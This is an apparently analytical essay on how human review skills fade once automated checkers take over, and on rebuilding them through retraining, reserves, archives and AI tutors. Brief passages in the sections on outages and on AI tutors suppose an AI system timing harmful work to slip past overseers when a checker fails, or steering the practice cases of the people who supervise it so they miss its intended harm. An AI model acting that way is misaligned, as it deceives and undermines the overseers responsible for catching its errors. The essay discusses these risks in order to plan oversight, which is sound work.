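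It also seems safe to infer that employing experts does not preserve a skill unless newcomers learn from them. Old herring were still swimming with the young ones when the herring stopped using the route to Møre. People are more flexible, but the British laser builders Collins visited needed personal contact too. This inference does not depend on what happened in Tasmania.

A profession may well need a minimum number of experts to sustain itself, but the animal cases are only suggestive evidence of such a threshold, and we can't use them to estimate it. Norwegian herring may have a threshold because a school has to travel together, whereas one team of reviewers can change its habits without the rest of the profession. Henrich's threshold has a different cause, and its value for any real human skill is uncertain. The success of live tutors with honeyeaters is also only suggestive. Contact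 with experts clearly helps people, but a bird's failure to learn from a loudspeaker is poor evidence that an adult engineer can't learn from good worked examples.

A skill can return after its last holder has died. Even the sheep began to migrate again, and people have more ways to reinvent a skill, although what they end up with may differ from what they lost. Human recovery also need not take generations. A flock has to wait for its young to be born and grow up, whereas an employer can start retraining adults immediately, provided that it still has somebody or something to train them with.

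## How long would rebuilding take, and how much skill must be held in reserve?

How long retraining takes depends on how much people have forgotten, how fast they relearn and, if most of the experts have gone, how many teachers remain. Until retraining takes effect, an organisation has only its reserve, the skill it held when its automated checks failed.

### How fast an unused skill fades

The best-known estimates come from the 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues, which combined 189 results from 53 articles. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reports that people in those studies had lost almost nothing within a day of training, but about 1.4 standard deviations after a year or more without practice. Someone who finished training ahead of 90 percent of the group would be ahead of only about 61 percent after losing just one standard deviation.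 However, half of the 1998 results came from gaps of a week or less, and only 2 percent from gaps of more than a year.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) draws on 457 reports, nearly the same collection that Tatel used. After about six and a half months without practice, people had lost half the accuracy they had gained in training. It took about 13 months to lose half the gain in speed. The review covers only skills with a physical component, such as suturing, so it excludes reading code. Code reviewers may forget faster, if the 1998 review was right about mental skills. However, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* combined 111 results from workplace training and found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations, with no clear linear relationship between the loss and the time away.

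Reading medical images is closer to oversight, and the results there also differ. Japanese nurse practitioners in *Effectiveness of point of care ultrasound (POCUS) simulation course and skills retention* scored 73 out of 100 on interpreting ultrasound images just after a course, and 72 four months later. In *Low Frequency, High Complexity*, people who had learned to examine the heart with an ultrasound probe in the esophagus scored 41 percent below full proficiency after six months. They could still obtain the three views that professional guidelines recommend, but had more trouble naming them and recalling how to adjust the probe.

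Pilots who stop flying may lose some of the skills that an overseer uses to notice a problem. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 airline pilots in simulators. Eight were flying regularly, eight had been away for 6 to 12 months and eight for 12 to 24 months. Collecting information, combining it and making estimates seemed to fade more than planning or communicating. Knowledge of how the cockpit automation works also seemed especially vulnerable. The groups were small, so these findings are only hints, and Lubold and colleagues think time away was not the only cause of the differences.

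These figures are hard to apply to a veteran. Most studies of skill decay in health care test novices or recent graduates, according to *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*. Even among them, the results range from a complete loss of keyhole shoulder surgery skills after six months to 80 percent retention of skills for keeping a patient's airway open. A reviewer with 20 years of experience may well forget more slowly, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

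### Why relearning is usually quicker

People who have lost a skill rarely have to start again from the beginning. Tatel describes an experimenter named Swift who taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for more than two years and then retrained in 11 days. Another early typist tested how quickly the skill came back after 25 years, and again after 50, and also found that relearning took less time than learning had.

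How far the skill comes back can depend on what the test measures. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues (2026) retested 25 medical students a year after an eight-hour course in stitching under magnification. The students put 12 tiny stitches in a silicone tube six millimetres wide. On the first attempt, they had kept about 76 percent of the speed they gained on the course and 68 percent of the reduction in errors. When they tried again after a five-minute break, they were as fast as at the end of the course, but the quality of their work had only partly recovered. Some of the apparent loss may have come from the lack of a warm-up before the first attempt. Even so, a manager who looked only at speed would have decided too early that the skill was back.

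The US Army ran a more practical test in 1993, when it recalled former combat engineers who had been out of active service for up to ten years. *Reacquisition of Skills by Combat Engineers Mobilized From the Individual Ready Reserve* (Wisher, Kern and colleagues, 1994) followed 76 of them through a five-day refresher, including three days on engineering tasks such as priming explosives and laying mines. Afterwards, 75 percent of the soldiers who had served a full tour reached the standard on a knowledge test, compared with 53 percent of those who had only had entry training. Aptitude made a bigger difference, with 93 percent of soldiers who had scored in the top half on the Army's entrance test reaching the standard, compared with 47 percent of the rest.

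Time away made no systematic difference, although the Army's policy was to recall the soldiers who had left most recently first. Wisher and colleagues give one possible reason: people remember how a job works for years and can rebuild a skill around that knowledge. This suggests that a veteran reviewer who has been away for five years could be a better choice for retraining than a newcomer who finished a short course last year. But the soldiers were volunteers relearning step-by-step procedures, with about one instructor for every six students. Tracing an unfamiliar fault may take longer to relearn.

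A rule of thumb for American private pilots does tie retraining time to time away. Flying's *Getting Back in the Seat?* cites the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's estimate that a returning pilot needs 45 minutes to an hour with an instructor for each year away. At that rate, a pilot would need at most ten hours after a decade.

The schedule of the original training also affects how much people forget. Arthur, Day and colleagues (2007), in *Decay, Transfer, and the Reacquisition of a Complex Skill*, trained 192 people for about 17 hours on a simulation of naval warfare, then gave them eight weeks off. People who had spread their practice over more days showed no loss of skill after the break, while those who had practiced over fewer days got worse. Once both groups resumed practice, they did about equally well. Spacing out training is therefore most useful for people who may have to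 act without warning, as reviewers do when their analysis service fails.

During the eight weeks off, the researchers also let 76 of the trainees watch videos of good and bad play if they wanted to, but only 22 did. People who watched videos, including some who were required to, did better on an unfamiliar mission but didn't remember the original one any better.

### Getting through the wait

Even quick relearning can't help with a change that somebody has to approve this afternoon. Gan and Gan turn this problem into a calculation by treating skill as a stock. If K is the stock now, q is the share of it that survives to the next period, and u is what practice and training add, then next period's stock is:

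K′ = qK + u

Suppose that training which starts when the checker fails first counts L periods later, and that nothing else adds to the stock in the meantime. The existing stock has to cover the current period and the L − 1 periods after it, while shrinking all the time. To stay at or above a required level K*, it must start at:

K ≥ q^−(L−1) × K*

In Gan and Gan's example, the required skill level is 1, 90 percent of skill survives each period, and training takes four periods to have an effect. A team that starts at 1 falls to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729, so it misses the requirement for three periods before training takes effect. To meet the requirement throughout, the team must have a skill level of 1/0.9³, or about 1.372, when the checker fails, which is about 37 percent more than the work requires.

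Gan and Gan made up these numbers and do not say how long a period is. The 2025 review of physical skills offers a rough guide. If people lose half of their gains in accuracy in six and a half months, at a constant percentage each month, they keep about 90 percent from one month to the next. Reviewers would then need the 37 percent surplus for a four-month wait and about 3.2 times the required skill for a twelve-month wait. However, the review fitted a straight-line decline, and nobody knows whether reviewers forget at the same rate.

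A team can need a smaller reserve if trainees are already on a course when the checker fails. In the same example, they might add 0.1 each period, which would exactly replace the loss, so a starting stock of 1 would be enough. The team may also need less if checking by hand during the outage keeps people in practice, or if the outage ends early. Resignations increase the reserve needed because they lower the share of skill that survives.

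### How a better checker can leave a weaker team

Gan and Gan also ask how much skill a well-run organisation would choose to keep. They simulate three organisations that differ only in the quality of their automated checker. Each organisation bears the full cost of every error it misses, and chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its long-run total costs. Skill fades by 15 percent per period. The checker is out of action 20 percent of the time, in outages averaging about eight periods.

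The table shows what happens when the checker fails after working well for a long time. The results are simulated and the parameters are invented.

| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Best checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Errors found while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors found when it fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
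| One period later | 75.6% | 56.7% | 36.2% |
| Five periods later | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| Ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, the organisation finds 99.3 percent of errors instead of 86.8 percent. When that checker fails, the staff find only 21.5 percent, while staff who had the weakest checker still find 75.0 percent. People with no training would find about 13 percent, so the staff who had the best checker have lost most of their advantage over novices.

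Human skill adds some evidence even while the checker works, but each extra piece of evidence catches fewer additional errors than the last. When the checker finds nearly everything, skill adds little and practice is no longer worthwhile, so an organisation in the model can cut back on practice without being careless. Over the long run, this organisation misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weakest checker. During outages, however, it misses 41.3 percent, compared with 23.0 percent.

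This result depends on people and the checker doing overlapping work. In *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), another economic model, a firm keeps its workers involved partly so that they can take over when the AI fails. Gan and Gan point out that if skill mattered only during failures, a better checker would not by itself make that skill less valuable. Some tools make expertise more valuable because only an expert can interpret their results.

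The team with the best checker recovers quickly once it starts to rebuild. It trails the team with the weakest checker by 53 percentage points at the start of the outage, by 14 after five periods and by 6 after ten. But in this simulation, training takes effect in the next period. If training took four periods, as in the earlier example, the team with the best checker would still find at most about a fifth of errors in the fourth period of the outage.

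A deliberate attacker would strike in the first period of an outage. Gan and Gan raise this possibility for AI systems that try to slip harmful work past their overseers, although errors in their model arrive at random. The average miss rate of 8.8 percent would understate the risk from such a system, because the team misses 78.5 percent of errors when the outage begins. To find 99 percent of errors during an outage, the middle team would need about six times the skill it has. Holding changes back until the checker returns looks more realistic than maintaining that much skill.

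Planning a reserve also requires knowing how long outages last, not just the checker's uptime. Two checkers may both be down 20 percent of the time, one in many short outages and the other in a few long ones. In the model, when outages are long, a first unit of skill is more than twice as valuable during an outage as while the checker works. An organisation facing long outages therefore has good reason to rebuild skill once one begins, but less reason to prepare during the long periods between them.

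### Measuring what people can still find

To use the reserve formula, an organisation has to put a number on unaided detection. The share of errors people find is not enough, because a reviewer who rejects everything will find them all. Gan and Gan suggest switching the checker off and giving reviewers a mixture of sound cases and cases with planted errors. The organisation then records how often they flag each kind and combines the two rates into a score called d′ (pronounced "d prime"), a standard measure of how well somebody can tell two things apart:

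d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Fifty percent becomes 0 and 5 percent becomes −1.645. Reviewers who flag sound and faulty cases equally often have a d′ of zero, however many errors they catch. In the simulation, the middle team finds 50 percent of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, so its d′ is 1.645. With its checker, the team finds 91.1 percent of errors and its d′ rises to 2.993.

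If people and the checker pick up independent evidence, the squares of their d′ scores add. The middle team's squared score is 2.71 unaided and 8.96 with the checker, so the checker contributes 6.25. Untrained people would have a squared score of 0.25, and subtracting that from 2.71 leaves 2.46 as the team's trained skill, the K in the reserve formula. To find 90 percent of errors unaided with the same rate of false alarms, the team would need a K of 8.31, more than three times what it has.

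The same test can reveal over-reliance on the checker. The organisation can score the checker alone on the same cases and compare that score with how much people improve when they use it. If people improve less than they should, they may be deferring to the checker, or they may be noticing the same things it does. Testing the checker again on new cases can also show whether it has got worse without anyone noticing.

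Such tests need many cases. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25. That is precise enough to tell the middle team from one that meets the 90 percent target, but not to detect the skill lost in a single period without practice. The cases must also resemble what reviewers will face. If the checker is likely to fail because the software has changed, reviewers need test cases from unfamiliar software. Tests with planted errors measure only whether reviewers can find the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

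### Why accepting more false alarms buys time

A team that is short of skill can compensate by acting on weaker suspicions. In the simulation, when the middle team lets its false-alarm rate go from 5 to 20 percent, the share of errors it finds without its checker rises from 50 to 78.9 percent. For the team that had the best checker, the share goes from 21.5 to 50.6 percent. The reviewers stop changes on less evidence, but their skill, measured by d′, stays the same.

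Accepting more false alarms also reduces the skill needed to meet a target. At a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, finding 90 percent of errors requires a K of 4.26, compared with 8.31 at the stricter setting. If skill fades by 10 percent a period, a team that just meets the target at the stricter setting could go six periods without training and still meet it at the looser one.

But the team also stops one in five sound changes, which somebody then has to check and clear. A software company can often tolerate that for a few weeks, especially if most of its updates aren't urgent. It is harder to justify in medicine, where a false alarm may send a healthy person for an invasive test.

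### When other people bear the harm

The results so far are for organisations that bear all the damage caused by the errors they miss. Often customers or the public bear some of it. If the middle organisation bears only 30 percent, it keeps less than a quarter as much skill, and when its checker fails, it finds 23 percent of errors instead of 50 percent. If it bears less than about 3 percent, it never invests in skill.

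Making organisations liable for the harm would give them more reason to keep skilled reviewers, but it would not guarantee a good reserve. In the model, the organisation with the best checker already bears all the harm, and it still finds only 21.5 percent of errors when the checker fails. A regulator that wanted a larger reserve would have to set a minimum directly. Aviation and nuclear regulators similarly require recent practice, though Gan and Gan would base the minimum on the share of errors people can find.

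They estimate the cost of a minimum that requires organisations to be able to find at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails. For organisations that bear all the harm, this requirement adds nothing with the two weaker checkers, because they already hold enough skill. With the best checker, it adds about 15 percent to total costs. An organisation that bears 30 percent of the harm would face extra costs with every checker, and the most with the best one, so it would have the strongest motive to resist the rule.

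### What if there are few teachers left?

In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation can always rebuild lost skill. In their appendix, the cost of training depends on how much skill the organisation adds, not on how much it already has. Training therefore works equally well with a hundred experts on the staff or none, and some of the simulations start with no trained skill. This is reasonable for a company that can send people on a course elsewhere, but it leaves out the case in which the experts who left were the only teachers.

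A simple calculation shows how much that could matter. Suppose it takes five years to train an expert, each expert can train two people in that time, and a fifth of the existing experts leave. These numbers are assumptions, not estimates for any real profession. If E is the number of experts at the start of a five-year round, the number at the end is:

E′ = (1 − 0.2 + 2) × E = 2.8E

A profession with 100 experts grows to 280, then 784, then 2,195, so it passes 1,000 in the third round. One with 10 experts goes to 28, 78, 220, 615 and 1,721, and needs five rounds. With no experts, the number stays at zero. The table adds the case of a single expert, and shows what happens if each expert can train only one person per round:

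| Experts left | Time to reach 1,000, two trainees each | Time to reach 1,000, one trainee each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 rounds (15 years) | 4 rounds (20 years) |
| 10 | 5 rounds (25 years) | 8 rounds (40 years) |
| 1 | 7 rounds (35 years) | 12 rounds (60 years) |
| 0 | Never | Never |

Losing nine experts out of ten adds about a decade to recovery if each expert trains two people, and two decades if each trains one. It does not make recovery take ten times as long. Losing the last expert is far worse than any earlier loss. Extra money would help mainly by freeing experts to teach, because hiring more trainees does little good if nobody has time to teach them.

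While the automated checker is down, each expert may be able to train only one person rather than two, because the experts also have to check the AI's work by hand. The calculation also optimistically assumes that every trainee finishes, becomes as good as the teacher and starts teaching at once. In Henrich's model, most learners fall short of the person they copy. But an expert might manage more than two trainees, and with six each, ten experts would grow to more than 1,000 in three rounds. The Army had about six students per instructor, but those soldiers were refreshing old skills, and zoo honeyeaters learned their song from live tutors only in small groups.

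*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) includes a teacher limit in a full economic model. Novices acquire tacit knowledge by working alongside an expert, so the next generation's skill depends on how many novices each expert employs. Experts employ novices to do routine tasks, and they have less reason to do so if machines take over more of those tasks. In the simple calculation above, the number of experts starts to shrink once five experts together train fewer than one newcomer per round.

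Newcomers also need the right kind of practice. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) models a firm where juniors become seniors only by working unaided on tasks where the AI tool's output can't be trusted. If juniors hand everything to the tool, the firm produces no new seniors while the old ones keep retiring. The remedy in the model is to reserve some difficult work for juniors, even though they will do it less well. However, the model's formula for new seniors depends only on juniors' practice, not on how many seniors are left to teach them, so it too may be overoptimistic about a firm that has lost nearly all of its experts.

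The "never" in the table assumes that nobody can learn the skill without a teacher. People might reinvent it, as the bighorn sheep reinvented migration, but the calculation doesn't estimate how long that would take.

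## Could records or AI systems teach a lost skill back?

Losing the last expert would matter less if newcomers could learn from the experts' records, or from an AI system that had picked up their skill. Software companies keep old versions of their code and many of the comments on it, so future reviewers would have plenty to read. Physicists, too, often have to learn from one another's papers. Harry Collins's study of the laser builders, and a later one on sapphire crystals, help explain why learning this way can go badly.

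### Papers that could not teach people to build a laser

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, about twice the pressure anyone else had managed. At high pressure, an electric discharge tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly through the gas, so the laser used pulses too short for an arc to build up. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports that anybody who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days, but people who had never built one could not learn how from written sources, even internal reports and unpublished drafts.

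Some of the omissions were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove you have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but didn't volunteer anything the visitors hadn't thought to ask about.

The builders left out other things because they didn't know these mattered. One laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which people had thought insignificant. A Canadian scientist from another laboratory realised this only because of his previous experience. Builders also stressed things that turned out not to matter. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A team that tried to follow this advice found it impossible. A British laboratory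 filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from somebody who knew all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed. This is a bad sign for a company that hopes a manager or technical writer can preserve its experts' skills.

The technology was new, and Collins admits that the field was probably unusually well suited to his argument. He also accepts that a laboratory could have reinvented the laser without help. Later articles were much more thorough. One included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American team that set out to follow the instructions began by phoning the authors to check that the tolerances were right.

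### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

For about two decades, physicists at Moscow State University reported that sapphire crystals had an extremely high quality factor, or Q, meaning that their vibrations die away very slowly. They measured values up to 400 million at room temperature. Several laboratories elsewhere tried to match this, because sapphire looked like a good material for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, but none got above about 50 million. Some Western physicists began to doubt the Russian results.

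To measure Q, an experimenter hangs a small crystal from a loop of thread in a vacuum, sets it vibrating and times how quickly the vibration fades. If energy escapes through the thread or the clamp that holds it, the crystal seems worse than it is. The Moscow group had advised in print that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touches the crystal. But nobody has the vocabulary to say exactly how much grease to use, as Collins (2000) points out in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*. When a Moscow physicist visited Glasgow, he sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow team copied him and found that only some people's skin produced the right grease.

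He also used fine silk where they had used steel wire, and hung the crystal on a much shorter thread. But the team thought that mainly they had learned patience from him. They used to accept a value once several runs agreed, while he would keep making tiny adjustments for days before he believed it. In June 1999, after a week in Moscow and two separate weeks with him in Glasgow, they measured a Q above 100 million.

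So a report can fail to pass on a skill even when the experts hide nothing. Collins notes that newcomers may not know what to ask, that people have to see some things for themselves, and that experts do some things without noticing. Records of code review could fail in most of these ways. A reviewer who studies a change for an hour and finds nothing wrong may leave the same record as one who barely looked, a click on "approve". Fogbank's makers likewise couldn't record the importance of an impurity they didn't know about.

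Some of this is easy to fix. Collins suggests that scientists report how difficult a result was to get, and gives an invented example in which the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs. A reader who knows that won't give up after 20 runs. Software teams could do the same for hard-to-find faults by recording how long the diagnosis took and which wrong explanations they tried first.

Personal contact was not strictly necessary even for sapphire. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had repeated the Russian result independently, using tungsten wire. But the Australians knew what value to aim for, whereas a reviewer looking for faults in new code usually doesn't know how many there are.

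### What AI adds to an archive

An AI tutor can answer questions and watch a learner try a task, at least when the work is on a computer. A journal article can do neither, nor could the loudspeakers that failed to teach zoo honeyeaters their song. The tutor could plant a fault from ten years ago in today's code, wait for the learner's diagnosis and immediately explain what she missed. She could practise on dozens of faults a week, whereas a reviewer of a reliable system might see only a few real ones a year.

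AI could also imitate an expert's reasoning, and might pick up habits the expert never noticed. A model trained on full recordings of reviewers at work could reproduce the order in which they opened files, even if none of them had thought to mention it. But somebody has to guess what to record, and make the recordings before the experts leave. An otherwise complete log of the TEA laser experiments would have been little use to a newcomer if it left out the inductance.

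De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) make a related point about product design in *Innovating with Generative AI*. They think some of the most original ideas come from people who have struggled with an unsolved problem themselves, and that AI systems trained on text probably can't replace that experience. Lack of first-hand experience seems less of a worry for software than for lasers. Unlike the people who knew all about the laser but had never built one, AI agents write and repair code themselves, though that doesn't mean they can teach people to do it.

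### Trials of AI tutors

Three randomised trials reported in 2026 tested whether AI tutors help students learn, and their results differ widely.

The most positive trial was in Sierra Leone. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes how it followed 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes. For eight weeks, teachers in half of the classes used Google's AI tutor in about half of their lessons. Students worked with it in pairs, and it mostly asked them questions and rarely gave solutions. Scores in these classes on a test set by an outside organisation rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than those in the other classes, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true benefit could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Students who were already good at mathematics gained the most.

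The effect was smaller in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), which followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Students who were behind in mathematics practised on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, where they could open an AI tutor with one click. They gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, and an estimated 0.14 for a full year of active participation. These gains are about what the platform produces without AI, perhaps because students seldom used the tutor. The median student messaged it in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake.

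The third trial found that access to an AI tutor lowered students' final grades. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 30 instructors at the University of Maryland, with 2,379 students between them, to courses with or without the tutor. The drop was 0.37 standard deviations when they compared sections of the same course, and 0.29 across all the courses, though the second result could more easily be due to chance.

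In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, the education professor Brendan Bartanen (2026) points out that only about 15 percent of the students with access to the tutor ever used it, and that only two instructors ended the term with it set to guide students rather than answer them directly. With so few users, the tutor could hardly have lowered average grades that much by teaching badly. The study therefore provides little evidence about what good AI tutoring can do.

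Two other studies support the more optimistic view. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, and students scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on assessments that ruled out AI help, most of them supervised exams on paper. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned people preparing for the GRE (an American graduate admissions test) to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains.

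### Why schools are an easier case

AI tutors can evidently teach some subjects well when people use them properly. School mathematics suits them because textbooks cover it thoroughly and a tutor can check an answer immediately. A lost oversight skill would be harder to teach this way, because the parts that are hardest to recover are the ones nobody wrote down, and overseers often have to make judgments whose results will not be clear for months, if ever.

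The students in Sierra Leone also had teachers, who set the aims of each lesson, wrote the opening prompts and led a discussion afterwards. Google considers the teachers' work to be as essential to the results as the AI. A team whose experts have all left has nobody to decide what its members should learn. Students who already knew more also gained the most from the tutor, whereas a team that has lost its skill would start from a low level.

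In Tennessee, students often didn't ask for help even after making a mistake. A reviewer who misses a fault may not know there is anything to ask about. She needs a tutor that already knows about the fault, or a person who does.

### Training for professionals

The trial with patent lawyers is still among the best evidence that AI can build professional skill, at least in people who are already experts. Other studies of professionals are encouraging but weaker.

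*Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026) includes a pilot study in which radiologists trained to spot cleft lip and palate before birth. Over four rounds of training and exams, those who trained with an AI system detected 86 to 90 percent of the clefts, compared with 77 to 83 percent for those who trained without it. This would be good evidence of learning, but much weaker if they could still consult the AI during the exams.

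AI can also play the patient. *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (Hasan, Epstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives clinicians practice conversations in 24 scenarios. The team's earlier randomised trial of a single kind of conversation found that this practice improved communication about serious illness. With the new version, 59 clinicians and students scored higher in their second conversation than in their first, but there was no comparison group, so they may simply have got used to the format.

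*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a system that checks clinicians' work during real visits. Over time, the clinicians who received its alerts became less likely to trigger a serious alert at the first check, and the study concludes that they had learned to avoid common mistakes. Learning on the job from immediate feedback is closer to oversight than classroom learning is. But the measure relied on the AI system to identify mistakes, so if the system misses some kind of error, clinicians could keep making that error while their record improved.

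### Learning from the system you supervise

That is a general problem with AI tutors for overseers. If the tutor is the system they supervise, or was trained on the same data, it may fail to teach them about that system's errors.

Suppose an automated checker finds 90 of every 100 errors, and a reviewer who learned everything from it finds 90 percent of the errors it can find and none of the others. On a test with all 100 errors, she finds 81. A colleague who learned elsewhere finds only half of the errors, but is equally likely to find any of them. These numbers are invented, but they show how a test score can mislead:

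| | Errors found working alone | Errors found together with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who learned from the checker | 81 | 90 |
| Reviewer who learned elsewhere | 50 | 95 |

The first reviewer is much more useful during an outage, but while the checker is running, she adds nothing and her colleague halves the number of missed errors. A tutor with blind spots might therefore be good enough for restoring a team's ability to cover for a broken tool, but it is a poor choice if the team must catch the tool's own mistakes. A test the checker wrote would hide this problem, because it would probably leave out the errors the checker misses, and the first reviewer would score 90 percent.

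No one appears to have measured how far people inherit an AI tutor's blind spots, but there is some related evidence. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, use the term mis-skilling for learning something wrong that looks like competence. They cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues (2026) in which medical students saw misleading explanations from an AI system. The students' diagnoses became less accurate than with no explanation, and their confidence stopped reflecting whether they were right. A tutor that is usually correct would do less damage, but learners might trust it more.

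A mis-skilled reviewer may be harder to help than one who never learned. A reviewer who never learned to read a certain kind of scan may know that she can't and ask for help, while the mis-skilled reviewer signs off on it.

The risk is worse if the AI system that trains its supervisors is trying to hide harmful behaviour. It can influence what they look for and what they regard as normal without telling them anything false. For example, it could choose practice cases that never include the kind of harm it intends.

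### Old cases, other tutors and human examiners

For many skills, the best safeguard is a collection of real cases with known outcomes. A hospital can test trainees on old scans from patients whose later surgery or biopsy settled the diagnosis. A software company can test them on past code changes that passed review and then caused a failure. The right answers come from what happened, so they do not depend on any AI system's output.

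For teaching a lost skill, records of outcomes matter more than records of experts' decisions. De Freitas and colleagues warn that an AI system trained on a panel's past choices of product ideas will copy the panel's biases, and they recommend training it on how the products did after launch. Similarly, a tutor that learned from old approvals would teach new reviewers to approve the faults their predecessors missed.

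But an archive contains only the errors that somebody discovered. Changes that reviewers rejected never ran, so nobody knows which of them would have failed. The cases also come from older systems, and a new model may fail in ways unlike any in the archive. Even a complete case may show a fault without showing how an expert would have noticed it.

A company could instead use a tutor from a different developer. As with Monperrus's independent reviewing agents, this helps only if the two systems make different errors. De Freitas and colleagues report that dozens of models tend to produce similar ideas because they draw on much the same training data. That is only indirect evidence about errors, since two models can suggest the same product and still miss different faults. The company could test both systems on its archived cases to see whether they miss the same errors, but this would not show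 whether both also miss errors that nobody has found yet.

Tsim and colleagues want human experts to audit what learners have absorbed from AI. This would make good use of a few experts, because one person can examine far more people than she can train. If AI tutors handled daily practice, ten surviving experts might each support many more trainees than the two assumed in the earlier calculation. An examiner can also ask a trainee to explain a correct answer, which may reveal that her reasoning was bad.

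However, the examiners have to keep doing the work themselves, or their own knowledge will go out of date as Collins's knowledge of physics did. They have blind spots too, and if there are only two or three examiners, a whole generation of reviewers may pick up the same blind spots. People who learned everything from the AI tutor can't take over as independent examiners when the last experts retire. From then on, only archived cases and new failures could show what the tutor had left out.

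## What keeps a rarely used skill alive, and who would pay for it?

An organisation that still has its experts can avoid much of this trouble by keeping them in practice. Some industries have done so for decades, but their methods differ considerably in what they preserve. A few make people deal with unexpected faults, while others mainly check attendance.

### Practice floors for reactor operators and pilots

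A practice floor is the minimum amount of recent practice a person needs to stay qualified. The US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) sets a strict one for nuclear power. A reactor operator at a power plant must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short must spend 40 hours on shift under a colleague's direction, and tour the whole plant, before resuming the job.

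Most shifts at a well-run plant are uneventful, so an operator could meet this requirement for years without handling an emergency. The regulations therefore also require an annual operating test. In the standard requalification programme, operators practise up to 27 manoeuvres and faults, 12 of them every year and the others every two years. These range from ordinary shutdowns to a loss of coolant and a malfunction of an automatic control system, and operators can use a simulator for any they don't perform at the plant. The list includes only faults that someone has anticipated. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can approve a different programme, and the rules may change. According to the NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), the commission expected to propose revisions in April 2026.

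The minimum practice required of airline pilots is much lower. eCFR's *Pilot qualification* requires a pilot to have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. An approved simulator counts, and Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* describes simulator landings as a routine chore for relief pilots on international routes. A pilot who misses the 90-day requirement must make three more takeoffs and landings under supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure and an instrument approach to the lowest permitted height. Under this rule, lapsed pilots therefore face a harder test than current ones, though other rules require regular checks of all pilots.

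The 90-day rule doesn't specify how much of a flight the pilot must fly by hand. The US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged hand flying in 2013 but did not require it. As Gan and Gan recount, auditors reported in 2016 that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots trained to monitor automation also stayed proficient at flying without it, and no good way to tell how often they practised.

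A software company could avoid that mistake fairly easily, because its tools can log every review somebody does with the automated checker off.

### Rebuilding a shrine every 20 years

At Ise Shrine in Japan, carpenters build new copies of the main buildings on a neighbouring plot about every 20 years, then take the old ones down. The custom dates from 690, and the latest rebuilding was in 2013. A carpenter can join one rebuilding as an apprentice in his twenties, do skilled work on the next in his forties and supervise a third in his sixties. Preparations take about eight years, so newcomers have plenty of time to work alongside experienced carpenters, and each generation sees the whole job.

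Carpenters rebuild the shrine at Ise every twenty years, which is a long gap between jobs. The British shipyard at Barrow had trouble testing its new submarine after a gap of about 17 years. But the Ise carpenters build to the same design each time, and they can work on other shrines and temples in between.

The rebuilding at Ise has lapsed once, for more than 120 years during the civil wars of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, largely for lack of money. It resumed at the Outer Shrine in 1563, after a Buddhist nun named Seijun raised donations. The craft had survived because carpenters elsewhere kept building in wood, though historians think some details of the shrine changed. The rebuilding evidently depends on people who value it enough to pay for it. In 2013 it cost about 55 billion yen, which came from the shrine's own funds and from donors.

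Aplin and colleagues want to protect animals' capacities to invent, transmit and retain skills. Rebuilding the shrine at Ise helps people transmit and retain a skill but gives them little practice at inventing anything. A software team could borrow the idea by having veterans and juniors build and debug a small service together without AI every year or two. That would keep the full sequence of the work familiar, but it would prepare the team for a strange fault only if one came up during the exercise.

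### Planted errors

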